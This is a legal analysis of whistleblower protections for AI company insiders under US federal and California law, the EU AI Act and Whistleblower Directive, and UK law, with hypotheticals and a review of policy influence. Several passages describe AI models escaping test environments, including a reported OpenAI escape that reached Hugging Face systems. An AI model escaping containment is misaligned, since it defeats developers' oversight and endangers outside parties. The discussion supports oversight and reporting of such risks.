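Suppose a safety tester at a large frontier developer in San Francisco emails her manager that a model may escape its test environment. Nobody has broken a law. A month later, the company dismisses her and cites poor performance.

Her best claim is under SB 53. Testing for escapes is part of assessing the risk of a loss of control, so she is probably a covered employee, and her manager is a permitted recipient. The act also lists escape among the kinds of conduct it covers. She may still have trouble showing that the danger was large enough. If her email said only that the model might escape, a court would have to guess at the harm. It would help if she had explained how the model could then have attacked a power grid, for example, and why she thought the damage could exceed $1 billion. If she can show that the danger was large enough, the email proves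 that her manager knew of her warning, and the short time before the company acted against her is some evidence that the warning was the cause. The company would need good records of poor performance, preferably from before her warning.

Section 1102.5 could help her even though the company had done nothing illegal, because it protects a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law, including a mistaken one. She could rely on it if she had read the company's safety framework and reasonably concluded that the test environment breached it, but not if she merely thought the environment was dangerous, though legal.

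The table shows how her position changes with her job and her contract. Each row assumes that she works where that law applies.

| Law | Safety tester on the payroll | Pretraining engineer on the payroll | Contractor who does the tester's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No, because she reported no securities violation | No | No |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | No, because her employer is private | No | No |
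| California section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably believed that someone had broken a law | The same | No |
| California SB 53 | Probably, if she had reason to fear harm above the threshold | Probably not | No |
| New York section 740 | Probably, if the danger was specific enough | Probably, on the same condition | Probably, on the same condition |
| Connecticut's 2026 act | Doubtful, because escape alone does not count | No | No |
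| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered as in California, but she cannot sue under this act | Probably not | No |

A pretraining engineer who noticed the same flaw would have a much weaker case in California, because finding it was not her job. An engineer responsible for securing the model's weights would fall between the two, and whether the law protected her would depend on how broadly a court read "covered employee".

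Contractors in California have the least protection, though LawAI suggests that someone who has worked full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is legally an employee. She would have to win that argument before a court considered her warning. For the same work in New York, she could probably sue under section 740 without proving that she is an employee.

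## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A tester's legal protection today depends on the state she works in and on whether she is an employee or a contractor. A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would give her a federal claim in every state. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026. How well it would work depends on a few phrases in its text.

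### Who could report, and what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It sets no minimum for revenue or computing power, so it covers a start-up with ten staff or a hospital that uses AI to read scans. The definition of AI includes software that learns from data, but excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. William Saunders's complaint that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models would fit this definition well. A model that breaks out of its test environment fits less clearly, because it may do so without anyone acquiring it.

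An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of the definition matters most, because few federal laws deal with AI safety and the danger does not have to meet a catastrophic-risk threshold like SB 53's.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A memo explaining how a particular model could escape its test environment next month would probably qualify. Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence probably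 would not, however grave the harm, because it describes the direction of a whole industry rather than a fault an official could inspect.

The bill protects an insider's reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or a violation, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### Whom she could tell

An insider could report to the US Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report internally to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill explicitly names members of Congress, whereas SB 53 leaves "federal authority" undefined, so it is unclear whether they are included.

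The list omits many of the audiences that insiders have chosen, including the press, social media, city councils, and private safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research. The bill would therefore probably not have protected the contacts with outsiders that preceded OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. It covers reports to people "working for the employer", which may not include independent directors.

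### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A dismissed insider would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the insider had not caused the delay in bad faith, the insider could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53.

Under the bill, a whistleblower must complain to the secretary of labor before going to court. The complaint follows the rules of the aviation whistleblower law, which sets a deadline of 90 days from the retaliation. Legal 500 says that the bill proposes a six-year period for claims, but that period applies only to starting the court case. Someone who relied on that figure and waited until the fourth month could lose her claim. Congress fixed a similar problem in 2010, when it lengthened the deadline for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from 90 to 180 days.

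The court deadline is also unclear. The bill bars a case filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the insider learns the important facts, without saying which limit prevails. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, take the deadline to be whichever comes later. They are probably right, because the bill adds an overall limit of ten years, which would be pointless if no case could start after six.

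An insider who wins a retaliation case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The ban on retaliation would also cover the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from blocking a former employee's share sales because she had reported the company.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, not even one that forces employees into arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually out of public view. Had it been law, OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreements to deny these remedies to a former employee who took a protected concern to Congress.

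### What the bill would add

Under the proposed Act, a contractor in San Francisco who warned a manager that a model may escape would no longer have to prove that she is legally an employee before her case could address the danger she reported.

The bill would also cover a pretraining engineer who described the same flaw to a senator's staff, although SB 53 probably excludes pretraining engineers and may exclude reports to senators.

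The Act could also protect people who report harms far below California's threshold. If it had applied when OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, she could have argued that her concerns about child safety described a substantial and specific danger and contributed to her dismissal. If a court had agreed, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her anyway over the discrimination complaint, which she disputes. OpenAI might well have succeeded, but a jury could have examined the evidence.

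### The gaps that supporters want to close

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest of the federal proposals but think significant gaps remain. In a longer analysis with Mark Gitau, they propose amendments, the most important of which concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond".

Gitau and colleagues argue that this wording would require an insider to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. They slightly overstate the burden, since she needs only a reasonable belief. But the wording is a problem for someone who reports a danger on the day she finds it. Her managers have had no chance to respond, so they have not yet failed to address the danger, and the company could argue that her first email was not about an "AI violation."

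They propose deleting the phrase and protecting reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does. The drafters may have wanted to give companies a chance to fix a problem before anyone told the government. If so, they could keep the condition for outside reports and drop it for internal ones.

The bill also leaves many outside evaluators unprotected. It defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, but an evaluator's salary usually comes from her own organisation, which may test a developer's model without payment. If the developer cut off her access for reporting it, she would probably have no claim. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the early history of Sarbanes-Oxley, when more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the complainant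 worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

Another weakness of the bill is that it doesn't say whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer spent a year out of work and a court doubled only her salary, she would get about $557,000, the same as if she had kept working. If the court doubled her equity too, she would get about $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues think the text probably allows the larger sum, but because courts disagree, they want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

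The ban on waivers does less for people who keep quiet because they believe their contract is enforceable than for people who know it isn't. Gitau and colleagues would therefore follow the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and forbid companies to impose or maintain clauses that could discourage a protected report. Their proposal would cover Google DeepMind's lifetime clause, for example, if someone could reasonably read it as a ban on telling American officials about a danger.

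Their boldest proposal is to protect some disclosures to the public. An insider could go to the press if officials or managers had not acted adequately within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile. They call this unprecedented in the United States, which is true mainly for private employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cancelled security missions on flights.

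The table lists the main remaining amendments.

| Problem | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| The bill protects reports of illegal conduct only when the law in question is federal | Add breaches of state AI laws, and name state regulators as recipients |
| A company that retaliates pays only what it owes the insider | Fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime |
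| Foreign staff may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs | Treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the person stay and work while the complaint is pending |
| The link between a report and a dismissal is hard to prove | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days, unless it can show otherwise |
| An insider may wait years for a ruling | Allow temporary court orders that keep her in her job |

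Temporary orders may be the least urgent of these, because the aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a case ends. The fine would make the largest difference. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $400 million for one act of retaliation, compared with $10,000 under California law.

### Objections

The worries about trade secrets and unfair claims that narrowed SB 53 apply more strongly to S. 1792, which covers more people and lets them report to more recipients.

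Information that insiders give to Congress could leak, because a company's confidentiality agreements do not bind members, who can also read a document aloud in the chamber without fear of a lawsuit. In 2024, Grassley's office gave the press a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers. That letter was only about contracts, but another insider's letter might explain how to get past a safeguard. The bill protects only a "lawful act", which should exclude hacking into a colleague's files, but it doesn't specify whether breaking a confidentiality agreement counts as lawful. The sponsors could address much of the risk by requiring insiders to send dangerous technical details only to an agency able to keep them secret.

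Employers can also fairly complain that the standards are vague. It is unclear what counts as an "appropriate" response, and the definition of AI covers a great deal of ordinary software. Senator Rand Paul raised a similar worry about a separate proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, asking in News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) whether doctors would have to build one into drug prescription analysis. Breadth is less of a problem in a whistleblower law, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a product. But an employer that never punishes a critic still has to pay lawyers if someone wrongly accuses it, and a vague standard makes such cases harder to end early.

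The objection that the bill duplicates existing law is weaker. Someone at a listed company who reports that it lied to investors about its models' security might have claims under the bill, Sarbanes-Oxley and a state law at once, and the bill doesn't coordinate them. But an engineer in a state with weak whistleblower laws has very little protection for the bill to duplicate. The bill also wouldn't make SB 53 redundant, since it doesn't require companies to run an anonymous reporting channel or to tell staff about their rights.

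### Paying people who report

S. 1792 offers whistleblowers no reward and, as drafted, has no obvious way to fund one. American reward programs usually pay whistleblowers a share of what the government collects, and the bill imposes no fines. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. That law could help an insider whose employer lied to the Pentagon to win a contract, but not one whose employer sold the Pentagon a dangerous model without deceiving it.

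The best-known evidence that paying whistleblowers encourages them to come forward comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so insiders there can often seek a reward under the False Claims Act. Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became known, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

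Money may not explain all of the gap between 41% and 14%. Health-care staff may also speak up because they have professional duties to patients. The study could include only discovered frauds, so it doesn't show what share of all fraud employees report. It also concerns misconduct that causes financial losses a court can calculate. A tester who gets a company to fix a weak test environment may have prevented a disaster, but there would be no recovered money from which to pay her.

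Congress could fund whistleblower rewards by adopting the fine that Gitau and colleagues propose. A 10% share of a $400 million fine would be $40 million, far more than most employees' equity. Rewards that large would attract some weak claims, and they would pay for proof of retaliation rather than proof of danger. A scheme meant to uncover dangerous models would have to pay for useful warnings even when nobody had broken the law, which neither American securities law nor the False Claims Act does.

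### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley's original co-sponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists four Democratic co-sponsors, so one more has joined since. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The sponsors clearly had cases like OpenAI's exit agreements in mind, since *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the government.

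The US Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Senator Chuck Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on the bill himself. In 2025, 22 groups urged Cassidy to support the bill, according to Grassley's office. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode, but no AI developers. The groups argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

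In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed amendment 6115, which would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as legislation it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered them.

Grassley's attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September also failed. Legal 500 does not identify an objector or a reason. Senators blocked two other AI safety bills that month, as Lau and colleagues report in their September roundup. Paul objected to the kill-switch bill, and a Republican objection stopped one from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objectors' reasons may not apply to Grassley's bill. The Senate has passed at least one other whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, on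 21 May, which protects contractors when a federal employee orders the retaliation, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026).

### The rival House package

Obernolte also co-wrote the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft had its own whistleblower protections, but they rate it below Grassley's bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena lists that act's main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and submitting to independent review, and does not list whistleblower protection among them.

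The FRONTIER Act would make Grassley's bill more useful because the duties in the FRONTIER Act would be federal law. An employee who reported that a company had concealed a safety incident would be reporting an "AI violation" and would not have to argue about how dangerous the incident was.

Passing the FRONTIER Act alone could leave some insiders worse off. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If that overrode SB 53's employee protections and nothing replaced them, a safety tester in San Francisco would lose her best legal claim. According to Lau and colleagues' November roundup, Trahan has since been rewriting the act to override only less stringent state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

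### The position in December 2026

In early December Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill, so Grassley's protections could in principle still become law through it. They were competing for attention with restrictions on chip exports to China, which House leaders of both parties wanted to add. Obernolte had hoped in September to combine his own package into one bill for a December vote, but Trahan was still rewriting its central safety measure.

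All bills that have not become law, including S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse when the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but the committees would have to start over. Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. They would therefore need some Republican votes, and three Republicans sponsored the bill in 2025. Republicans will also lose the committee chairs, so a Democrat will decide whether the labour committee takes up the bill.

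## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Insiders who work in Europe already have some legal protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, financial services and data protection. Since August 2026 it has also covered the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply the Directive, so it relies on an older law, which protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a rule.

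### How Article 87 connects the AI Act to the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the article.

The protection began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), changed much of the Act's timetable. It did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until those duties apply, an employee who says her company ignores one of them is not describing a current breach, although the Directive also covers breaches that are "very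 likely to occur". The duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, kept their original dates.

A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so an insider's rights depend partly on where she works. In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had found weaknesses in several, including in their protection against retaliation. They also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws.

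### Internal, external and public reports

The Directive protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. She keeps that protection even if an investigation later finds no breach. A "breach" includes conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of a rule, which should help someone who reports a company for following the wording of the AI Act while evading its aim.

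An insider can start by reporting within the company. Employers with at least 50 workers must run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The feedback must explain what the company has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, so these deadlines benefit its European staff when a safety concern is also a suspected breach.

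She can also go straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage people to use internal channels where these would work and carry no risk of retaliation, but can't make this a condition of protection. The authority has the same seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. It must also tell her the final outcome of any investigation.

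The Directive protects a public disclosure, for example to a newspaper, in any of these situations:

- She reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
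- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

The Directive comes closer than *A Right to Warn* to defining when other processes have failed, because three months of silence usually counts as failure. If an authority replies on time but weakly, an insider can be less certain that the process has failed, since a court may disagree with her about whether the response was "appropriate". The Directive's reference to irreversible damage fits insiders' fears about losing control of AI unusually well. But even in an emergency, she must be disclosing a breach of EU law and not only a danger.

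### Proof and contracts

In court, the insider has to establish that she made a protected report and then suffered some detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike under SB 53, she doesn't first have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The Directive leaves the employer's standard of proof to national law.

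Retaliation includes dismissal, threats, bad references and blacklisting across an industry. Blacklisting matters in AI because a few companies employ most of the specialists.

An employer cannot use a non-disclosure agreement or a trade-secrets claim against a whistleblower who reasonably believed that she had to reveal the information to expose a breach. No contract can waive these rights. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Member states must punish people who knowingly report false information, which gives companies some protection too.

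### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the first of its kind in the world. AIWI advised on the drafting of the channel's policies, so it is not fully independent, but it did say it could not verify the channel's protections in practice.

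According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, someone with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, attach documents, and write in any EU language. An encrypted inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, writes that officials have seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to say whether the AI Office can handle the case, and three months, or exceptionally six, to report on what it has done. AIWI adds that three staff members receive all the reports and need consent to share the insider's identity with anyone else.

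The tool accepts reports about general-purpose models and about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists forbidden practices, transparency and high-risk systems among the subjects that reports can cover. Members of the public use a separate complaints form, which requires them to identify themselves.

For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no new legal protection. The Commission warned users that the law did not yet protect them from employers who accused them of breaking a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The Directive already covered product safety, and AIWI argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so some insiders may have been protected anyway.

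The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for reports received or acted on. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, if those statistics are held centrally, but this duty does not apply to the AI Office. Publishing the number of reports received and investigations opened each year would show whether insiders trust the channel, without identifying any of them.

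### What a report can trigger

A report to the AI Office has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

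Suppose that a safety tester tells the AI Office that her managers received a memo about a weak test environment and ignored it. The Commission could then take these steps:

1. It could demand the memo, since Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* extends to any information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.
2. It could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
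3. It could ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out these options.
4. It could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 3% fine for a company with revenue of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion, a serious sum even for a frontier developer. The tester would get none of it, because the AI Office pays no rewards.

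The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. They can't enter an office in San Francisco under these rules, so they will often depend on someone who knows which documents to request.

### A researcher in San Francisco

A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but the Directive will probably not protect her from her employer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act binds companies that place models on the European market, wherever they are established, so her employer can breach it. But Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers only working relationships governed by EU law. Citizenship makes no difference, so an American with a French contract would qualify.

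Californian law doesn't protect her either, because the AI Office is not among the outside recipients that SB 53 lists. AIWI suggests she might get protection through the SEC if her information also shows that the company misled shareholders, but she would have to file separately. She would be wise to see a lawyer first and perhaps to send the same facts to California's attorney general. Otherwise, she depends on the AI Office keeping her name secret.

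### A contractor in Paris

A contractor who tests models in Paris has much stronger legal protection than one in California. The EU Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people and anyone who works under a contractor or subcontractor. It treats early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that it had never employed the contractor.

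He may still be unable to use the internal channel, because companies have to open it only to their own workers. He could go to a French authority or the AI Office instead, and the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies as much as those who report to national ones. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the tool existed. They also point to France's Defender of Rights, a public body that supports whistleblowers, and the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of charities that can help with legal, financial and psychological problems.

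### A danger that breaches no article

The Directive was designed to enforce EU law, so it does not protect a warning just because the danger is serious. Like American law, it would probably not protect Jacob Coxon's claim that companies are racing towards superintelligence, because no article of the AI Act forbids them from trying to build it.

Warnings about more specific dangers are more likely to be protected. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, so an insider can often describe a neglected danger as a breach of that duty. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity around such a model.

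The copy of the Act published by the Emerging Technology Observatory excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A tester who thinks an unreleased model may escape could therefore be reporting something the Act does not yet regulate. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the drafters may not have meant that phrase to cover a laboratory test that accidentally reaches a real company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the Directive would protect a report about a model that a company uses only internally.

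National law can fill part of the gap, because the Directive sets only a minimum. French law, for example, also protects people who report a threat to the general interest, so the contractor in Paris might have a claim even if the model's developer had broken no rule.

The AI Office's reporting tool covers more than the law behind it. According to AIWI, the office also welcomes reports on other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An insider may therefore send the office a report it welcomes and still not be protected by the Directive.

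### The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A disclosure about such a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law, and the Act sets no minimum number of victims. It covers employees, agency staff and many contractors, but not everyone who is genuinely self-employed.

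The Act's use of the word "likely" could be a problem for AI staff. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), which concerned a company's legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted it as more probable than not. If tribunals apply that interpretation to safety, a tester who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% might seem not to qualify. She could reply that the Act requires that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be harmed, and that a 10% chance of disaster already endangers them. This is a sensible argument, but a tribunal would have to accept it.

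### Britain's missing regulator

A British worker can qualify for protection fairly easily when she reports a concern to her employer. Outside the company, the simplest route is to report to a "prescribed person", a body that ministers have officially listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that her concern falls within those subjects and that her information is substantially true.

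The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and Ofcom for communications. None of them regulates frontier models as such. The Health and Safety Executive is probably the nearest fit for a warning about a dangerous model, because its subjects include dangers to the public from people's work, but its inspectors mostly deal with places like factories and building sites. Members of Parliament are also listed, but only for subjects that another listed body covers.

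The UK government's AI Security Institute understands frontier models because it tests them. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to order changes or fine anyone. Ministers could add it to the list of bodies that can receive protected disclosures by order, without a new Act. That would quickly give insiders an expert body to report to, but companies might become less willing to cooperate with the institute.

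If no listed body is suitable, an insider has to rely on the rules for wider disclosures, which cover disclosures to the press or anyone else. She must believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer already, or reasonably fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A tribunal considers whom she told, so a confidential report to the AI Security Institute should be easier to defend than a post on social media.

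A researcher in London has to predict how a tribunal will judge her before she can tell whether the law would override a contract term such as Google DeepMind's lifetime clause.

Retaliation is harder to prove in the UK than in the EU. An employee can win a claim for unfair dismissal only if her report was the sole or main reason she was fired. If a manager fired her partly over a warning but mainly over missed deadlines, she would lose that claim. For lesser punishments, the employer must show why it acted, and the employee can win if her report materially influenced the decision.

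Recent proposals have addressed only parts of the problem. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, which could be an obvious addition to the list, but bills like his rarely pass without government support. Parliament amended whistleblowing law in the Employment Rights Act 2025, but the change concerned reports of sexual harassment. The charity Protect wants employers to have a legal duty to investigate whistleblowers' concerns, which would help a tester whose managers don't reply.

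### The two systems compared

A tester reporting a clear breach of the AI Act would be better off in France than in the United Kingdom, because she could report to an expert body and her case would be easier to prove. If the danger breaks no rule, she may be better off in the United Kingdom than in an EU country whose law goes no further than the Directive.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
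| Legal trigger | A breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose. Some countries go further | Several kinds of wrongdoing, or a likely danger to health or safety even without a breach |
| Recipient | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office | The employer or a listed body, none of which regulates frontier models |
| Burden of proof | The court presumes retaliation, and the employer must justify its action | The report must be the main reason for a dismissal. For lesser punishments, the employer must show why it acted |
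| Public disclosure | Protected after an authority fails to act in time, in an emergency, or if reporting to an authority would be risky or futile | Protected if reasonable and not for personal gain, usually after telling the employer. Easier for exceptionally serious failures |

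## What insider warnings have changed

Whistleblower laws govern how insiders who speak up are treated, but they don't require anyone to act on the warning. Insiders speak up mainly to change how companies or governments behave. By December 2026, two and a half years after *A Right to Warn*, there was enough of a record to look for such changes.

### How to judge influence

To judge whether a warning changed policy, it helps to ask whether official action followed the warning soon enough to be a plausible response, whether the insiders' wording or proposals appear in a bill, what reasons lawmakers gave for acting, and what they would probably have done anyway.

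Timing alone is weak evidence that a warning changed policy. On 9 September 2026, one day after Jacob Coxon's post, Governor Newsom signed two bills creating state frameworks to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup. The post did not lead to these laws, since a governor can sign only what the legislature has already passed. Wording shared between a warning and a bill is better evidence, although legislators also copy from older laws. The reasons legislators give can mislead, because politicians benefit from mentioning whatever voters are currently discussing.

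The last test matters most, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened that year without the warning. The best available check is to see which bills existed before the warning.

### Whistleblower law after the 2024 warnings

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, is the bill most clearly linked to an insider warning. Senator Grassley introduced it less than a year after his office received the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter, and its sponsors justified it by citing the kind of restrictive agreements that former OpenAI staff had exposed.

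The bill's wording is less clearly drawn from the warnings, since its central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law for federal employees. But applying that standard to AI companies addresses the main complaint in *A Right to Warn*, that whistleblower protections don't cover dangers that break no law. The bill's definition of a security vulnerability also centres on the theft of models, which William Saunders warned the Senate about in 2024, though many people in Washington were already worried about foreign spies.

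Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws since the 1980s and might eventually have written one for AI staff anyway, but OpenAI's documents gave him more reason to do it in 2025. The insiders therefore strongly influenced the bill, though Congress has not passed it.

California passed a law, SB 53, but how much the insiders contributed to it is less certain. The state legislature was already considering an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, when *A Right to Warn* appeared in June 2024. SB 53 does protect some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, which is close to what the signatories wanted. The table compares their requests with both texts.

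| Request in *A Right to Warn* | SB 53, in force | S. 1792, pending |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk | Forbids contracts that block protected reports, but not bans on public criticism | Lets no contract waive its protections, but does not forbid bans on public criticism |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Requires an anonymous internal channel, with regular reports to directors | No |
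| Support for open criticism, including in public | No | No |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential evidence after other processes fail | No | No |

Legislators accepted that insiders should be able to warn officials, but left out nearly everything about warning the public. The insiders' influence on California's SB 53 seems to have been moderate, and some of it has spread to Illinois, which modelled its own law on California's.

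*A Right to Warn* came out 11 months before the federal bill appeared and almost 16 months before Newsom signed SB 53. The three months since Coxon's resignation are therefore a short time to wait for a law.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, staff at the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100 signatories, and other counts exceed 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

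The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They were asking for less than a pause, because the government could develop ways to slow companies down without using them.

Signatures from senior staff don't commit their company, but Anthropic had already taken a similar position in June, when it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. OpenAI's position was more awkward. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries about losing control, but he has also said that the company pursues self-improving AI because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier", according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. The heads of the main companies did not publicly back a slowdown together until September.

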